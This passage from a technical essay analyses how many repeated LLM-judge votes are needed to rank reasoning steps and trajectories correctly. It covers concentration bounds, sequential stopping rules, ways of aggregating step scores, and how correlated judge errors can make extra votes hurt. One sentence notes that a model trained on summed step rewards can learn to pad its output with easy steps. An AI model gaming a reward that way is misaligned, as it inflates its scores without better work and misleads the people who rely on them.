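| Wang and colleagues' bound | 300 | 300 |
| Hoeffding, paired differences | 150 | 150 |
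| Hoeffding, separate votes | 75 | 75 |
| Chernoff | 74 | 45 |
| Normal approximation | 33 | 21 |
| Exact, ties count as failures | 38 | 25 |
| Exact, ties broken at random | 34 | 21 |

The Chernoff bound still gives about twice the exact number of votes. Its exponential rate is right, but it leaves out a factor in the true probability that shrinks slowly as m grows. With 74 votes per step, the balanced judge's actual failure rate is about 0.9%, not 5%. According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), Hoeffding's own bounds also lacked certain factors, and nobody improved them until Michel Talagrand inserted some of the missing factors in 1995.

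The normal approximation, by contrast, is too low when ties count as failures, because it replaces whole-number vote counts with a smooth curve on which an exact tie has no probability. It also comes with no guarantee. The bounds remain useful when one knows only a minimum value for J. For example, if J is at least 0.2, putting 0.2 into exp(−mJ²) gives a bound that holds however the judge's errors divide between good and bad steps.

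### Three votes per step

With few votes, the bounds are nearly useless. For example, a fairly good judge might have p₊ = p₋ = 0.8, so that J = 0.6, and vote m = 3 times on each step. Because the two rates are equal, every vote is correct with probability 0.8, which makes the exact calculation short. The number of correct votes is Gₘ + (m − Bₘ), which exceeds m exactly when Gₘ > Bₘ. The good step therefore wins when more than half of the 2m votes are correct.

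Here there are six votes, each correct with probability 0.8. The three outcomes are:

- At least four correct votes put the steps in the right order, with probability 0.246 + 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.901.
- Exactly three correct votes give a tie, with probability 0.082.
- Two or fewer correct votes give the wrong order, with probability 0.017.

The true chance of a tie or a wrong order is thus 9.9%. The other methods give:

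| Method | Chance of tie or wrong order |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' bound | at most 76% |
| Hoeffding, paired differences | at most 58% |
| Hoeffding, separate votes | at most 34% |
| Chernoff | at most 26% |
| Normal approximation | about 3% |
| Exact | 9.9% |

Most of the failures are ties. Breaking them at random raises the accuracy from 0.901 to 0.942. If the judge instead votes on both steps again until the two votes differ, the good step wins the tie-break with probability w/(w + u) = 0.64/0.68, or 94%, which raises the overall accuracy to 0.978. Ties are rare, so this adds an average of only 0.12 pairs of votes per comparison.

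Three votes help much less when the judge is weaker. With three votes, the balanced judge with J = 0.2 ranks the two steps correctly 54% of the time and ties them 28% of the time. Breaking ties at random brings its accuracy to 68%, compared with 60% for a single vote. For three votes to reach 95% with ties counted as failures, a judge must be right about 85% of the time on both kinds of step, or J of about 0.7.

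### One good item among many

Rankings often have to pick one item out of several, as when a system generates 16 candidate steps and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that one of the N candidates is good and the rest are bad. The good one can now lose to any of N − 1 rivals. The union bound handles this: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances. Combined with the Hoeffding bound for separate votes, it gives

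P(the good item fails to come first) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−mJ²).

Solving for m gives ln((N − 1)/δ)/J² votes per item. For J = 0.2 and a 5% target, 2 candidates need 75 votes each, 16 need 143, 100 need 190 and 1,000 need 248. The votes per item grow with the logarithm of N because each extra vote cuts every rival's chance by the same factor. The total grows slightly faster than N, and is 2,288 judgements for 16 candidates.

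The comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same votes on the good item, but the union bound still holds. If the good item receives few favourable votes, it may lose to several rivals at once. The sum counts each loss separately, although together they are one failure, so the true failure rate is lower than the bound.

If any good item will do, having several makes the task easier, because only one has to beat every bad item. Ranking every good item above every bad one is harder. With eight of each, there are 64 pairs to get right, and the bound rises to 179 votes per item. Nguyen and colleagues also use a union bound, adding up each wrong answer's chance of catching up with the right one.

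### Stopping when one step leads

A fixed m wastes votes on easy cases. If the first ten votes on one step are all "good" and the first ten on the other are all "bad", another 28 votes on each are unlikely to change the order. A sequential rule draws votes in pairs, one on each step, and stops when one step has k more "good" votes than the other.

The probability of stopping with the right winner follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the good step k ahead, and swap the gains and losses. The result is a sequence of the same length that ends with the bad step k ahead. The first sequence has k more gains than losses, so it is (w/u)^k times as likely as the second. This ratio holds for every such pair of sequences and therefore for their totals. Since one of the two steps eventually gets k ahead,

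P(right winner) = w^k / (w^k + u^k) = 1 / (1 + (u/w)^k).

The good step's lead grows by J per pair on average, so the average final lead is J times the average number of pairs. The final lead is k if the good step wins and −k if it loses, so its average is also k(2P − 1), where P is the probability that the good step wins. The average number of pairs is therefore k(2P − 1)/J.

| Lead k | Balanced judge: accuracy | Average pairs | Lenient judge: accuracy | Average pairs |
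|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 1.9 | 79.4% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 6.7 | 93.7% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 12.6 | 98.3% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 18.5 | 99.6% | 19.8 |

The balanced judge needs k = 4 to exceed 95%, which takes 18.5 pairs on average. That is about half of the 38 pairs that a fixed number of votes would require, and there are no ties. However, about 8% of comparisons are still undecided after 38 pairs.

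The first row also shows the risk of stopping a fixed-size vote early. Someone who plans 75 votes per step but stops as soon as one step is ahead is using k = 1, and with the balanced judge will rank the steps correctly only 69% of the time. The guarantee for 75 votes applies only if they collect all the votes before ranking the steps.

Abraham Wald developed the theory behind such rules in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test compares two hypotheses by how likely the observations so far are under each, and stops when the ratio of these likelihoods passes an upper or lower limit. Here the hypotheses are that the first step is the good one and that the second is. When the two votes agree, the ratio doesn't change, because the pair is equally likely under both hypotheses. When only the first step gets a "good" vote, the ratio is multiplied by w/u, and when only the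 second does, it is divided by w/u. A lead of k corresponds to a ratio of (w/u)^k, so stopping at a lead of k is exactly Wald's test.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. So when votes are drawn in pairs from a judge with known rates, no other stopping rule can match the accuracy of the lead-by-k rule with fewer votes on average.

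Win-Vector's *Sequential Analysis* (2015) describes Wald's version for comparing two manufacturing processes. An inspector tests one item from each process at a time, ignores pairs in which both pass or both fail, and plots the rest on a chart with two parallel stopping lines. Ignoring the pairs that agree reduces the comparison of two unknown rates to testing whether the remaining pairs favour each process half the time.

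Sequential voting extends to many candidates. In each round, the judge votes once on every remaining candidate, and the system drops any that fall k votes behind the leader. The chance that a good candidate ever falls k votes behind a particular bad one is (u/w)^k, so the union bound applies again. With the balanced judge and 16 candidates, one of them good, k = 8 keeps the chance of losing the good candidate below 5%. As long as the good candidate remains, each bad one drops out after at most 40 rounds on average, compared with 143 votes under the fixed-size bound.

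### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the same rule to answers in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt contained the strategy, so the language model only had to work out the next move and the resulting position in each call. For every move, the system sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other.

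In the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. If a single answer is right with probability p, the probability of choosing correctly is then p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). This is the earlier formula with p in place of w/(w + u), the share of disagreeing pairs that favour the good step. To get a million moves right, each one must be almost certain, but the k this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 95% chance of getting all million right, the formula gives k = 3 if a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand, and k = 8 if it is wrong one time in ten.

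Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with an error rate low enough for k = 3. The system discarded overlong and badly formatted answers before counting votes, and completed the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The system would also have succeeded under the simpler rule of accepting the first answer to receive three votes.

Three votes were enough because the model was already right on almost every move. By contrast, when the two votes from a balanced judge with J = 0.2 disagree, they favour the good step only 69% of the time. To have the same 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 separate comparisons right, this judge would need a lead of 21 and about 105 pairs of votes per comparison.

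### When the rates are unknown or equal

Choosing k requires an estimate of w/u, which usually comes from a set of labelled steps. For answer voting, *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) decides when to stop sampling without fixing the answer probabilities in advance. After each sample, it calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the answers so far support the claim that the current leader is the model's most probable answer. Sampling stops when this factor passes a threshold or the number of samples reaches a preset maximum. Three matching answers may be enough, while a split vote leads to more sampling.

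Sequential rules also work poorly when the two steps are of equal quality. Van Eeden points out in *A Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Comparing Two Unknown Probabilities* that Wald's paired test always declares a winner, even when the two rates are the same. When both steps are good or both are bad, neither tends to pull ahead, so the comparison takes longer and either step is equally likely to win. With the balanced judge and k = 4, two equally good steps take 33 pairs on average, compared with 18.5 for a good and a bad one. With the lenient judge and k = 3, they take 50 pairs instead of 14.5.

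The rule therefore uses the most votes when there is no difference to find. Van Eeden's remedy is a test with a third possible result, that the two rates are about equal. A simpler remedy is to limit the number of pairs and record a tie when the limit is reached, although some real differences will then be recorded as ties.

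## From step votes to a score for the whole trajectory

The results so far cover ranking two steps, but choosing between whole solutions requires one score per trajectory. Correct rankings at every position aren't enough to produce that score. Suppose trajectories A and B each have five steps and one error, at step 2 in A and step 4 in B. With enough votes, B wins at step 2, A wins at step 4, and the other three comparisons are between steps of equal quality, so the rankings don't determine which trajectory is better.

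Wang and colleagues don't face this problem, because their theorem and training rule compare only steps at the same position. Anyone who uses step votes to choose among several attempts needs a rule for combining the votes into a score for each attempt.

### Four rules

Let vₜ be the share of "good" votes for step t. Suppose the steps of a four-step trajectory receive 5, 4, 2 and 5 "good" votes out of 5.

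| Rule | Score of a trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | number of "good" votes on all steps | 16 |
| Average vote share | (v₁ + … + v_T) / T | 0.8 |
| Weakest step | smallest vₜ | 0.4 |
| All must pass | "pass" if every step's majority label is "good" | fail |

The first two rules rank trajectories of equal length in the same order. The last rule has only two possible scores, so it produces many ties.

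Published judges use these rules and several variants. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct to get the probability that all of them are. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same with a generative judge. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, take the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean. The mean scored slightly higher than the others, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

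Sums and means are more common for agents. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, describes them as the typical choices. *SeekJudge* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, averages the step scores so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on problems with images, uses the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of the T step scores. It also tries the share of steps judged good and the position of the first error.

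All of these rules assume that a vote concerns the step itself. If a step's score estimates the chance of eventual success, it already reflects everything up to that point, so multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked much better than the product or minimum for judges trained on such estimates, and that the opposite held for judges trained on correctness labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last step's score worked best, likely because its judge was trained on estimates of eventual success too.

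The choice of rule doesn't always matter much. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between using the minimum, average, product or last of the step scores. Their tests compared attempts at the same problem by the same model, which may have similar lengths. The rules differ far more when lengths differ or when one step decides the outcome.

### Counting votes over T steps

Take two trajectories of T steps, one of which has d more good steps than the other. Each step gets m conditionally independent votes. Exchanging a bad step for a good one adds J to the expected number of "good" votes per round, so the better trajectory leads by mdJ on average. The two totals contain 2mT votes, each worth 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

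P(tie or wrong order) ≤ exp(−m d² J² / T).

With T = d = 1, this is the earlier bound for two steps. T appears in the denominator because steps of equal quality add noise to both totals without adding to the lead. The chance of failure is at most δ if m ≥ T ln(1/δ) / (d²J²).

If d is a fixed fraction f of T, the bound becomes exp(−m f² J² T), and longer trajectories are easier to rank because the lead grows in proportion to T while the noise grows only as √T. Suppose p₊ = p₋ = 0.8, so that J = 0.6, and one trajectory has T/2 more good steps than the other. A single vote per step then guarantees at least 95% accuracy for trajectories of 34 or more steps. If the difference is T/4, the same guarantee requires 134 steps.

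The opposite case is a single fatal step, with d = 1. The votes needed per step grow in proportion to T, and the total number of judgements in proportion to T², because votes on the other T − 1 positions add noise that obscures the one relevant difference. For T = 20 and a 5% error target, the same judge needs 167 votes per step, or 6,680 judgements for the pair.

In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that under the product rule, the expected squared error of the score's logarithm grows at least linearly with T, unless errors on nearby steps cancel too strongly. For judges that score a whole solution at once, they prove a bound that doesn't depend on length, but they assume that such a judge's error variance doesn't grow with length. A larger error in the score doesn't necessarily worsen the ranking, since the gap between the two scores may grow faster.

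In their experiments, a generative step judge did tend to gain less over majority voting on answers in subject areas where solutions had more steps on average (correlation −0.61). A generative judge of whole solutions tended to gain more in those areas (+0.40). Combining noisy steps may not be the only cause, because the filter that selected the step judge's training examples had removed many of the long ones.

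### Requiring every step to pass

Requiring every step to pass works badly without voting, even when a single error ruins a trajectory. At p₊ = 0.8, a clean 20-step trajectory passes with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1%, so nearly every comparison is a tie between two rejected trajectories. Taking the majority of three votes per step raises this probability to only 11%.

More votes help quickly, however. Let p be the smaller of p₊ and p₋, and suppose it is above one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a step's majority label is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²). Two trajectories have 2T labels, so the union bound gives

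P(any label is wrong) ≤ 2T × exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

The number of votes per step is therefore ln(2T/δ) / (2(p − ½)²), which grows only with the logarithm of T. For T = 20 and the same judge, this is 38 votes instead of 167. Only 21 of the 40 labels have to be right, the 20 on the clean trajectory and the one on the fatal step, so 34 votes per step are enough.

The weakest-step rule does better still, because it keeps the vote shares. It can fail only if the fatal step gets at least as many "good" votes as some step of the clean trajectory. There are T such comparisons, each with a failure chance of at most exp(−mJ²), so ln(T/δ)/J² votes per step are enough, or 17 for T = 20.

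The table gives the votes per step for p₊ = p₋ = 0.8, one fatal step and a 5% error target.

| Steps per trajectory | Total count | All must pass | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 42 | 30 | 13 |
| 20 | 167 | 38 | 17 |
| 100 | 833 | 47 | 22 |
| 20, calculated without bounds | 50 | 19 | 9 |

The last row assumes that all the other steps are good and that the majority labels use an odd number of votes. All three guarantees overstate the number of votes needed, but this doesn't change the order of the rules.

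As with single steps, majority labels fail for the lenient judge with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, while the other two rules still work. For this judge and T = 20, the guarantee holds with 1,498 votes per step when trajectories are scored by counting votes, and with 150 when they are scored by their weakest step.

The weakest-step rule also has drawbacks. With many votes, a trajectory with one bad step gets the same score as a trajectory with five, 1 − p₋. With few votes, the rule penalises long trajectories, because they have more steps that could score low by chance. At three votes per step and p₊ = 0.8, some step gets at most one "good" vote in 42% of clean 5-step trajectories and 89% of clean 20-step ones.

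### Wrong orders that more votes make certain

A ranking can be wrong because of noise or because the expected scores are in the wrong order. In the second case, extra votes make the mistake more certain. This happens when J is negative. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it also happens in answer voting when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one.

The table shows what four trajectories score with unlimited votes when p₊ = p₋ = 0.8, assuming the judge calls a wasted step bad as often as a wrong one.

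| Trajectory | Total per round | Average | Weakest step | All must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all good | 8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | pass |
| 20 steps, 5 bad | 13 | 0.65 | 0.2 | fail |
| 5 steps, 1 harmless waste | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.2 | fail |
| 20 steps, 1 fatal error | 15.4 | 0.77 | 0.2 | fail |

If trajectories are ranked by total passing votes, the 20-step trajectory with five bad steps beats the clean 10-step one by an average of 13 to 8 with one vote per step. With three votes per step, the clean one has less than a 1% chance of tying or winning. Each extra step adds to the average total even if it is bad, because the judge passes 20% of bad steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) makes the same objection to adding up step rewards, and a model trained on such totals can learn to add easy steps.

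The number of steps can also depend on formatting. *PRISM* (2026), a method that uses a step judge to improve and select solutions, looks for explicit step markers and otherwise splits the text at blank lines. If a trajectory's score is its total number of votes, an extra blank line in the middle of a correct step could nearly double the votes for the same reasoning.

Averaging removes this reward for length, but it makes an error count for less in a longer trajectory. One bad step lowers the average by J/T, which is 0.12 in a 5-step trajectory and only 0.03 in a 20-step one. So the 20-step trajectory with a fatal error averages 0.77 and ranks above the sound 5-step one with a harmless wasted step, which averages 0.68. With 20 votes per step, averaging produces this wrong order about 98% of the time.

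Dilution also appears in measured scores. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked language models by the average score of their reasoning steps, and the lowest-ranked model still got about 77% of the top score. The paper attributes this to averaging, which gives credit for valid steps inside flawed solutions. When it added penalties for the first error and for bad formatting, the scores agreed better with human judgements.

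Multiplying vote shares can also rank a long, clean trajectory below a short one with a fatal error. If good steps get 80% "good" votes on average and bad steps get 20%, the product for a clean 20-step trajectory tends to 0.8²⁰, or 0.01, as votes accumulate. For a 5-step trajectory with one bad step, it tends to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.08. Multiplying makes sense for probabilities that each step is correct, but vote shares aren't such probabilities. Here, a share near 0.8 after many votes means that the step is almost certainly good. The geometric mean avoids this particular reversal, giving the clean trajectory 0.80 and the flawed one 0.61. But a single step without any "good" votes still makes both the product and the geometric mean zero. With three votes per step, that happens to about 15% of clean 20-step trajectories.

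### Fatal errors and harmless waste

The weakest-step and "all must pass" rules both tie the last two trajectories in the table, because each trajectory has one step that the judge usually rejects. The votes don't contain the information needed to separate them. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, for example, a vote of −1 can mean either an error or a lack of progress.

Asking about correctness and usefulness separately would supply it. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores each step once for validity and once for redundancy. For validity, taking the lowest step score worked much better than either kind of mean. For redundancy, the means worked slightly better than taking the most redundant step, possibly because those scores were noisier and averaging smoothed them. This fits how the two faults differ, since one invalid step can ruin a solution while redundancy adds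 up gradually. If the judge votes on validity alone, the weakest step scores 0.8 for the short trajectory and 0.2 for the long one, which ranks them correctly.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of steps with each of several kinds of fault and multiplies the reward by a separate penalty factor for each kind. It keeps every factor above zero so that no single fault can cancel the whole reward. Such a limit suits wasted steps better than fatal errors, for which a score of zero may be right.

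An error can also be harmless because the model later corrects it. Lee and colleagues found that their step judges did particularly poorly on *ProcessBench* solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, and that larger judges did worse than smaller ones. They suggest that the larger judges had learned more thoroughly that everything after an error is wrong. A strict rule rejects solutions with a corrected error even if the judge labels every step correctly.

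### When later steps inherit an error

The number of differing steps, d, depends on how the steps after an error are labelled. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that this choice doesn't affect the solution's score in the theoretical optimum. A perfect judge finds the first error under either convention, but with a noisy judge the choice greatly changes the number of votes needed.

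Suppose a 20-step trajectory goes wrong at step 3 and never recovers, while its rival has no errors. If later steps count as good when their own arithmetic is right, d is 1 and counting needs 167 votes per step. If later steps inherit the error and count as bad, d is 18 and one vote per step is enough, with a failure chance below 0.3%. Inheritance therefore makes early errors easy to detect by counting, but it doesn't help when the error is in the last step, because d is then 1 under both conventions.

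*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to treat steps as linked. It scores a step by the chance that an ideal solver would still reach the right answer after it. If such a solver is much more likely to continue correctly than wrongly from a correct state, this chance rises with each correct step and falls further with each wrong one. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) found that judges of correctness were better at detecting errors in early steps, while judges of future success were better in later ones. Adding the two scores raised selection accuracy among 512 attempts at a set of Chinese exam problems from 47.3% to 50.4%.

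The gain from inheritance depends on the judge rejecting the later steps independently, with a separate query for each. Many generative judges instead review the whole trajectory in one run. If the judge misses the error at step 3, it may also accept all 17 steps built on it, so the run's 18 verdicts behave more like one vote than 18 independent ones. To be safe, we can treat each run's total as a single random quantity between 0 and T, which weakens the bound to exp(−m d² J² / T²). The number of runs needed per trajectory then rises from one to 11 when d = 18. It is 3,329 when d = 1, although that figure allows for the worst possible dependence between steps.

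### Reusing votes on a shared prefix

Trajectories often share their first steps because a search program branched them from a common beginning. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), for instance, the program extends each partial solution in four ways, scores all the results and keeps the best three.

Suppose two trajectories share their first s steps. If the judge votes on those steps once and both totals include the same votes, these cancel in the difference between the totals. Only the remaining T − s steps contribute noise, so the bound becomes exp(−m d² J² / (T − s)). With 15 of 20 steps shared and one fatal difference, the votes needed per step fall from 167 to 42. The judge also votes on 25 steps instead of 40, so the total falls from 6,680 judgements to 1,050. If only the last step differs, 9 votes per step are enough,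 the same number as for comparing two single steps.

Drawing fresh votes for each trajectory would lose this advantage, because the two sets of votes on the shared steps would differ by chance and the requirement would stay at 167. Reusing votes is valid as long as the judge is given only the current step and what came before it. If the judge is given the whole trajectory, its pass rate on a shared step may differ between the two trajectories because the later text differs.

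The noise from shared steps cancels exactly in totals, and in averages if the trajectories have equal length. If the lengths differ, the shared steps carry different weights in the two averages, so some of their noise remains. Under the weakest-step rule, a shared step that scores low by chance can give both trajectories the same minimum and hide the difference between their endings. Under the "all must pass" rule, a false alarm on a shared step fails both trajectories, which also hides the difference. Comparing only the steps after the branch avoids these problems.

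Votes after the branch don't help to compare trajectories with different beginnings, though, and a search that drops a good beginning too early loses every trajectory that would have continued from it. In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) measured this loss for a model that fills in a masked text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. They started with eight candidates per problem and discarded some partway through. In 37% of cases, keeping only the highest-scoring candidate removed every candidate that would have reached a correct answer, compared with 10% when they kept the top four.

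## Shared errors and accuracy that differs from item to item

The formulas so far use one pass rate for all good steps and another for all bad steps, but with real judges the rates also vary within each group. A judge may catch an arithmetic slip nearly every time and an invented fact almost never, and asking again doesn't change which errors it tends to miss. In that case, more votes improve some rankings and make others worse.

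### Each step has its own vote rate

Suppose a judge evaluates the baker's faulty step, "48 − 15 = 36", 1,000 times with the same prompt and passes it 700 times. The votes are conditionally independent, but every run uses the same model, prompt and step. As we add votes, the share of "good" votes therefore settles at the judge's vote rate for this step, about 0.7, rather than at 1 − p₋, the average pass rate for bad steps.

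Bruno de Finetti proved that this picture applies to any exchangeable sequence of yes/no verdicts that could go on forever. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many verdicts are "good", not on their order. Any such sequence behaves as if a rate q were picked at random and a coin that lands "good" with probability q were then flipped once for each verdict. When a judge evaluates a step chosen from a large pool, the choice of step sets q. The verdicts are independent given q, but when q is unknown, each "good" verdict is evidence of a high q and so makes another more likely.

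Even this much independence requires a separate call for each vote. If a later call includes the earlier verdicts, or one call covers several items, the votes can influence each other. Grouping items can also change the vote rates. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, every judge tested scored lower on coding work when one call covered four or five criteria instead of one, and one judge lost 35 points.

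With unlimited votes, the judge ranks a pair correctly if the good item's vote rate is higher than the bad item's. The limiting ranking accuracy is the share of compared pairs where this is true, plus half the share with equal rates if we break ties at random. The condition p₊ + p₋ > 1 still applies to any two items if p₊ and p₋ are the judge's accuracies on those items. If they are averages over a pool, the condition guarantees nothing about the limiting accuracy.

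### An example where votes hurt

Suppose a judge passes each good step with probability 0.8. It catches half of the bad steps with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.15. Its average p₋ is 0.55, so its average J is 0.35. But the bad steps have vote rates of 0.05 and 0.85, and the second is higher than the good steps' rate of 0.8. The table gives the accuracy of ranking by vote share, with ties broken at random.

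| Votes per step | Against easy bad steps | Against hard bad steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.444 | 0.715 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.697 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.323 | 0.661 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.588 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises at first because the easy comparisons, with a gap of 0.75 between the rates, are reliably ranked correctly after a few votes. The hard ones have a gap of only 0.05 in the wrong direction, so it takes hundreds of votes before they are consistently ranked wrongly. Someone who compared one vote with three would see an improvement and might well add more votes. If every bad step had the average pass rate of 0.45 instead, 25 votes would give an accuracy of about 99.7%.

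The average can also understate how well repeated votes rank steps. Suppose 90% of good steps each have a 50% chance of passing the judge, the other 10% never pass, and every bad step has a 46% chance. A single vote's accuracy depends only on the average pass rates, so with an average J of −0.01 it is right 49.5% of the time. Unlimited votes still rank 90% of pairs correctly, because their accuracy depends only on how often the good step has the higher pass rate.

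Ranking accuracy also depends on which pairs we compare. Suppose the judge passes good and bad steps at rates of 0.9 and 0.7 on one task, and 0.4 and 0.2 on another. Within each task, enough votes always give the right order. Across tasks, a bad step from the first beats a good step from the second, so if we draw one good and one bad step at random from the pool, accuracy can't exceed 75% however many votes we take. Choosing among several attempts at one task avoids this problem, unless the attempts differ in ways that affect the judge.

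Length may be one such difference. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. Either way, a judge like this could rank a short failed run above a long successful one.

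### When voting curves rise, fall or turn

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out every shape that accuracy can take as votes accumulate. The theory covers majority decisions between two labels. Each item has a probability q that one vote on it is correct, and q varies across the population. When we go from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3, the probability of a correct majority on one item changes by

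C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 of the 2n + 1 votes. The two new votes matter only if the old majority was one vote wide and both new votes go against it. The last factor gives the direction: voting helps items with q above one half and hurts those below. The middle factor gives the duration. It shrinks fast for items far from one half, which settle after a few votes, and slowly for items close to it.

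Items at q and 1 − q have exactly opposite effects at every number of votes, so they cancel, leaving only the surplus of items above one half over items below it at each distance from one half. Liu weights this surplus by twice the distance, calls the result the signed voting signature, and proves that the signature and the whole accuracy curve determine each other. If the items above one half outweigh those below at every distance, accuracy never falls. If the surplus changes sign between distances, accuracy can change direction as votes are added, because the items nearest to one half dominate the later changes.

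All five of Liu's example populations have a single-vote accuracy of 75%:

| Population | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 always right, 1/4 always wrong | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2/3 always right, 1/3 with q = 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| 7/12 always right, 5/24 with q = 0.6, 5/24 with q = 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.792 |
| 7/10 with q = 0.9, 3/10 with q = 0.4 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.700 |
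| 24/49 always right, 25/49 with q = 0.51 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 1.000 |

In the fourth population, most of the gain from the items at 0.9 comes within five votes, while accuracy on the items at 0.4 keeps falling. The last population eventually reaches perfect accuracy, but it is still below 79% after 101 votes. Some possible populations have a curve that changes direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls together never add up to more than one half.

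This also applies to ranking by majority labels, where q is the vote rate for a good step and one minus the vote rate for a bad step. With an odd number of votes and random tie-breaking, the ranking accuracy of majority labels on randomly drawn pairs equals the average of their accuracy on good and bad steps, so it follows one of Liu's curves for a population that is half good and half bad. In the example with hard and easy bad steps, ranking accuracy rises from 0.675 with one vote to 0.711 with three, and approaches 0.75 as the number of votes grows.

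Majority labels therefore do better than vote shares in this case. Good steps and hard bad steps all get the label "good", so a coin flip breaks the tie between them, whereas vote shares always rank the hard bad step above the good one. If ties count as failures, both methods score 0.5.

The classification doesn't cover vote shares, because they compare two counts with each other rather than with a fixed threshold. It also doesn't cover votes among three or more possible answers. Liu shows that if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the most frequent answer in the limit of many votes is always wrong when all the errors agree, and always right when they split evenly between two wrong answers.

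### What a few repeats can reveal

Measuring a voting curve requires items with known labels and several votes on each. Liu proves that r votes per item determine the accuracy for every odd number of votes up to r. For larger numbers of votes, those r votes generally give only a range of possible accuracies. Testing more items makes the measured part of the curve more precise but doesn't extend it. Small differences in the measured part can also become large as votes are added. A judge that is right 51% of the time on every item has an accuracy of 52.5% with nine votes and approaches 100% with more, while one that is right 49% of the time has an accuracy of 47.5% with nine votes and approaches 0%.

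Liu's earlier paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), uses two votes per item to bound the accuracy with more votes. The two votes give the average accuracy and the probability that both votes on an item are right. For the rise-then-fall population, these are 0.75 and 0.615. Any population with these two values has a three-vote accuracy between 0.76 and 0.84, so two votes per item are enough to show that three will help here. But the accuracy approached as votes are added could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 1, so we can't tell from two votes per item whether a hundred would help.

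Extrapolation is safer when few items have q near one half. If q is at least 0.3 away from one half for every item, 25 votes bring accuracy to within about one percentage point of its limit. This condition is an assumption about the judge that a few votes per item can't confirm.

### Correlated votes

Another way to describe shared errors is by the correlation between votes. Score each vote 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and let p be the average score. Each of the m votes has variance p(1 − p). If any two votes have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the vote share:

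p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

With independent votes, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as m grows. When ρ is positive, the variance can't fall below ρp(1 − p). The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the same loss as an effective sample size. The average of m correlated votes has the same variance as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

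The meaning of this floor depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose we draw a bad step at random from the example pool and collect votes on it. The votes are correlated because they share a step, and ρ is the variance of the vote rates divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.16/0.2475, or about 0.65. For estimating the judge's average pass rate, nine votes on one step are then worth about 1.5 votes on separate steps, so it is better to test more steps. The floor does not apply to estimating the vote rate of this particular step, because the nine votes are independent given the step, and collecting more would let us measure the rate as precisely as we like.

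A high ρ in a pool can come from accurate judging as well as from shared mistakes. If the pool mixes good and bad steps, a perfect judge has ρ = 1, because its votes on any step always agree. Studies of shared mistakes therefore usually correlate errors instead of votes.

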